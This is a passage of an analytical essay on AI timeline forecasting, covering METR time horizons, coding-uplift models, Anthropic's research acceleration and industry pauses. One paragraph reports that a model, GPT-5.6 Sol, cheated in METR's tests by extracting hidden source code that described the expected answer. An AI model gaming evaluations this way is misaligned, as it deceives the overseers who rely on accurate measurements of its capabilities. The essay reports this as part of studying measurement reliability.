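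People who agree about benchmark scores can therefore disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. A major difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reflect progress towards HLMI, so even a score they both predicted could change Lifland's HLMI forecast but not Erdil's.

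Nor do accurate short-term forecasts tell us whose long-term forecast to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between accuracy in its tournament and views on the long-term risks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the word "naively" when it starts to draw a conclusion about timelines from the survey's good benchmark forecasts, and the caution seems right. (It also describes HLMI as covering only cognitive tasks, while Epoch AI thinks the survey's definition included robotics, so it isn't even clear what the respondents expected by 2030.)

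A few early milestones therefore don't justify halving the remaining time, at least for HLMI. Subtracting only the two years already gained may be too little, because it assumes that progress returned to the expected pace as soon as the milestones arrived. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, their new date of 2042 fell between the dates these two adjustments give.

### Why early arrivals are easier to count

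A list of milestones that AI has already reached will make almost any set of forecasts look too late. Imagine thirteen milestones that researchers all expected in 2030. One arrives each year from 2024 to 2036, so the forecasts are right on average. But by the end of 2026 only three have arrived, and they came six, five and four years early. Someone who looks only at those three will conclude that researchers' forecasts are five years too late.

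The real record has the same selection problem. The tournament's olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could have an answer by 2025 only if AI won early. Excluding that question raises the experts' average probability for the AI outcomes from 24.6% to 30%, and the superforecasters' from 9.7% to 12.2%. Both averages are still low, so selection alone doesn't explain the tournament result.

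The two LEAP cases above are a biased sample of the panel's forecasts, because underestimates of progress can be identified sooner than overestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute can report as early as January that a model has beaten an end-of-year forecast, but nobody can be sure that progress has fallen short until December. The panel's accuracy will be clearer once all its 2026 questions have resolved.

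The record includes no late milestones. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also included solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In their chart of the forecasts, this milestone comes slightly after HLMI, even though HLMI should include it. Sarma and colleagues report that LEAP's experts disagree widely about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

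The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, would be far earlier than forecast if mathematicians confirm it. But the survey requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and a mathematician was working with Claude. Whether the proof counts will depend on how much human help the scorer allows.

The remedy is to fix the date and the list of milestones in advance, then count successes and failures together. Levermore did this for the 2016 tasks and found no overall bias. Nobody seems to have done it for the 39 tasks of 2023.

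### What would show that the 2023 forecasts are wrong

A new survey with an earlier date would show that researchers have changed their minds, but they could be wrong again. Evidence that the 2023 forecasts themselves were too late would look like this:

- A judge scores all 39 tasks at the end of 2028 and finds clearly more successes than the 2023 probabilities add up to.
- By about 2028, AI can do most of the tasks that researchers expected around 2033. In the table above, halving the wait predicts this and a two-year shift doesn't.
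- AI meets the physical milestones early too, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee or wiring a new house.
- Before 2030, AI manages research tasks that researchers put more than ten years away, such as carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference.

The opposite evidence would be just as specific:

- By the end of 2029, nobody has shown that AI can build the payment site or imitate the song. This allows the extra year in the definition of "feasible".
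- In 2033, AI can do fewer than half of the 33 tasks that researchers gave at least a 50% chance by then.
- AI keeps setting records in maths and coding, but the dates for the physical tasks pass one after another. The HLMI date would then be too early, even if most individual forecasts had been too late.

Repeating Levermore's calculation with the 2023 forecasts would give the best evidence. The forecasts were too late if halving every waiting time improves their score, and too early if lengthening every waiting time does. Scoring text, coding and robotics separately would help, since errors in different areas cancelled out last time.

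Waiting for HLMI could soon give evidence that the 2023 forecast was too late, but not that it was too early. The forecast gave only a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive before the end of 2027, so arrival by then would be surprising. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, HLMI's continued absence would not be equally surprising until around 2103. The tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists has the same weakness. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would count heavily against the superforecasters, but we would learn almost nothing from a "no".

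## From faster measured progress to an earlier arrival date

METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled changed forecasts by very different amounts, even among people who accepted it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.) Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the report made Greenblatt think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. thezvi had already expected roughly what METR found, and made only minor changes in response.

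Both reactions make sense. Fast progress should make a forecast earlier only to the extent that it exceeds what the forecaster expected, and only if it is relevant to the milestone she is forecasting.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a task's length to the AI's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less than two hours.

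| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected an error that had made some recent values up to 20% too high. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, also gives a long-run doubling time of about seven months and mentions a possible acceleration since 2024.

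Some of the measured speed depends on the choice of tasks. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the new tasks and 165 days with the old ones.

The newest measurements are very rough. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that we therefore can't tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also analyzed its own assumptions and estimated that correcting for errors in the task times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything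 from 0% to 60%.

Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

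It can therefore be hard to tell a real surprise from noise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15. After the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. A steady rise from five hours to 24 would have given about seven hours in February, which is still inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so that result alone could have been noise. But Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in April, eight months before the end of the year, and two high results in a row are harder to dismiss, even if both are imprecise.

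### The capabilities index and the laboratories' own figures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after AI has mastered any one of them. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The average gain was about ten points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about sixteen a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Most of this acceleration happened in 2024, and the pace has been fairly steady since.

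Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months. This agrees with the faster estimates from METR's data but only weakly confirms them, because the rule comes from the same models.

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Rodriguez reports that at the beginning of 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. Neither figure measures the speed of research, which may hardly increase if engineers spend the time they save on checking the AI's code.

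METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring speed by tracking how quickly the models improve. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its competitors, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

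For predicting when AGI will arrive, 1.4 may be the more relevant figure, because a company that is catching up with the leaders improves quickly without bringing AGI much closer. But METR's data on Anthropic include three unreleased models, and there is no comparable public data for other companies. If OpenAI also has much better unreleased models, 1.4 is too low.

### From a trend to a date

To turn a time horizon into a date, one needs a target and a doubling time:

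time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current value)

If the target is a working month of 167 hours and the current value is 16 hours, the target is 10.4 times the current value, or 3.4 doublings away. The table's starting point is the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 10 months | early 2027 |
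| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | 14 months | summer 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 24 months | spring 2028 |

The starting value has a small effect on the arrival date. If the true horizon in April was 30% shorter than 16 hours, the date moves two months later with four-month doublings and about four months later with seven-month doublings. But we can't tell from any single measurement how far along this path AI is. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month.

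It is also unclear what AI with a one-month horizon could do. It would succeed at month-long tasks only half the time, and METR's tasks are self-contained software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knows the project would often be much faster.

The automated coder needs a much longer horizon, if any horizon is enough. Kokotajlo's requirement is a working year at 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview at that rate, so reaching a working year would take 9.3 doublings. At four months each, that is 37 months, which gives spring 2029. His median in April was mid-2028, so he evidently expected the doublings to get shorter. That could happen because AI speeds up AI research, or because an AI that can work reliably for a month may need few new skills to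 work for a year. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up, and that this can lead to vastly different dates.

### The coding-uplift model

Because of this weakness, the AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus one.

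Its simple model has three inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling of uplift minus one every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

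| Uplift now | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Doublings | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 4.25 | early 2030 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the group's fuller model, adds only three or four months. The other two inputs matter more, and both are uncertain.

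The values 1.04 and 1.2 for today's uplift come from a METR study that measured how much AI helped programmers. METR thinks they are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The value of 4 is the average answer in an internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

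In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had answered with little effort, and that a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

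The growth rate comes from similar surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues. If staff always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, the growth rate is still correct. But the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth may come from comparing different people and different averages.

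### The fuller model

Kokotajlo's published median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gave. The group's fuller model lets progress speed up as AI takes over more coding. It starts from effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute. The model projects how effective compute will grow, estimates the level needed for an automated coder, and runs many simulations with different inputs to get a range of dates.

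There are three ways of setting that level, which the group calls anchors:

- The time-horizon anchor extends METR's measurements to the horizon that an automated coder would need.
- The uplift anchor uses today's uplift and its growth. The group gives it the most weight.
- The revenue anchor uses the yearly revenue that a leading AI company would have when it reaches the milestone. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

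The revenue anchor can also mislead, because combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no single company does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. If Anthropic starts with 20% of the revenue and keeps growing tenfold a year while the rest keeps growing 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow and uses five- to sevenfold a year.

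The agreement between the three anchors is weaker evidence than it seems, because each is converted into a level of effective compute and then dated using the same projection of compute growth. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. Kokotajlo also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The comparison moved his forecast one month earlier.

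Brendan Halstead trusted the model less. He lowered his modelled chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for things the model might be missing. He also suspects that AI's ability to code may improve faster than its judgement and trustworthiness. If so, uplift could grow more slowly once people spend most of their time checking AI's work.

### From automated coding to AGI

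An automated coder speeds up AI research by much less than it speeds up coding. Suppose coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it 20 times faster. The same research then takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 20 = 52.5%

of the time it took before, so it goes 1.9 times as fast. The team still has to choose ideas, wait for experiments and interpret the results. (It could also change how it works, for example by trying many more ideas, so the true gain may be larger.)

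The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, also requires research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments are worth running. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The milestone after that is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's August update forecast somewhat slower progress through these later steps, because a company must train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that going from the automated coder to AI matching top experts would take at least six months, whatever the forecasting model calculated. Kokotajlo's median dates in August for the automated coder and the superhuman researcher were about a year apart.

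High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is further away because it includes physical work. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. If both double at the same rate, visual computer use is five to seven doublings behind software. That is about two years if each doubling takes four months, or three to four years if it takes seven. For making coffee in the real world, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at only about two minutes. Reaching a working month from there would take 12.3 doublings, or four to seven years at those rates. But this is a single measurement, so we don't know whether horizons for physical tasks grow nearly as quickly.

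### Benchmarks and real work

Critics of METR's chart doubt that it measures anything that matters for AGI. In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care put into the tasks but objected to measuring difficulty by human working time and to the sweeping predictions people drew from the chart. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed too few people and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists many of the ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer scores them, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

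These are good reasons not to take a 16-hour horizon literally, but weaker reasons to ignore its growth. If AI's horizon on office work is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, and this ratio stays the same, AI reaches any given level of real work 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months if each doubling takes four months. The criticism would move dates by many years only if the horizon on real work also grew more slowly than on METR's tasks.

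Naam argues that it is slower. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed, since an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR hires. Adjusting for a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which is only about two doublings.

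Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings, which would take about three years at four months per doubling but more than nine at one doubling a year. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which rate is right. Researchers may also give better models harder work, which would lower the measured success rate even as the models improve. Still, this is the best evidence against a simple extrapolation, and it would become much stronger if the gap kept widening for another year.

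### Whether research has doubled in speed

Until recently, sceptics could also point out that Anthropic itself had found no sustained doubling of its research speed. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It later reported speedup factors of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 in their system cards (the technical reports released with new models).

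This argument is now much weaker. Anthropic's threshold for concern is two years of progress in one, and Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's latest IPO filing says that the company has now crossed its own threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

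Researchers still disagree about what caused the faster pace, and therefore about how long it will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which gave a one-time jump. After allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of 1.4. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

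METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, although spending on other things may have contributed. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders can more easily evaluate an independent check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, which used public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up agreeing with it.

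A lasting speed-up moves a distant date much further than a one-time jump does. If the whole field kept progressing twice as fast as a forecaster had assumed, an HLMI date of 2047 would move to about 2037. At 1.4 times the assumed speed, it would move to 2041. A one-time jump would bring it forward by perhaps a year.

### Open-ended research, compute and language models

AI may write most of the code at a laboratory and still be unable to do good research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and newer models have come out since. The finding doesn't conflict with METR's, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research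 mainly as an assistant. It is a reason to forecast a later date for the superhuman AI researcher, but a much weaker reason to do so for the automated coder.

A shortage of computing power could also slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, links the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies used little computing power for it at first, so they could increase the amount quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicts that growth in the horizon will slow from tenfold a year back to about threefold in 2026 or 2027. Ord has also predicted appreciable slowing from 2027.

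Such a slowdown would hardly affect near milestones. If it began in January 2027, it would delay the 50% horizon reaching a working month by three or four months, but a working year by about eighteen months. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms in the twelve months to autumn 2027. It isn't confident about this, and a slowdown after that would be consistent with its findings.

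Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has a more basic objection. He doesn't think language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, better language models bring automated coding closer but are little evidence about when HLMI will arrive.

One reply is that newer systems are better at learning in unfamiliar situations, an ability critics thought they lacked. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI learns to handle new puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that competitors can't use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. The benchmark's organisers caution that closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, so LeCun's objection still applies, though it has less support than before.

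A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether LeCun is right. Suppose she gives his view 40%, and under it a 10% chance of HLMI by 2035. If language models are enough, she says 40%. Her overall chance is

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

If the progress of 2026 raises the 40% to 60% and changes nothing else, her overall chance rises by twelve points instead of twenty, to 40%. She should probably also become a little less sure of LeCun's view, which would add a few more points.

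### Pauses and calls to slow down

In 2026, AI companies also began to hold back some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, paused more of it in September, and dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

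A pause delays arrival without making the milestone technically harder to reach. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so the possibility of a pause doesn't affect them. A forecast of when AGI will actually arrive has to account for that possibility. If a forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a pause long enough to prevent AGI by then, the overall chance by 2030 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

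The pauses so far have been too short to matter much by themselves. A two-week pause in training delays progress by at most about two weeks, and probably less, because companies continue to build data centres and can catch up afterwards. A pause of several years under an international agreement would matter more, but the disagreement over Amodei's call suggests that such an agreement isn't close.

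Withholding a model from release affects some milestones more than others. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so a company that kept its best model to itself would directly delay that milestone. The same company could still have an automated coder that it used only internally.

News of a pause can even be a reason to expect a milestone sooner. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it considered the model too risky to release. A forecaster who hadn't expected such a system before 2028 learns that AI is further along than she thought and that companies may take longer to release what they build.
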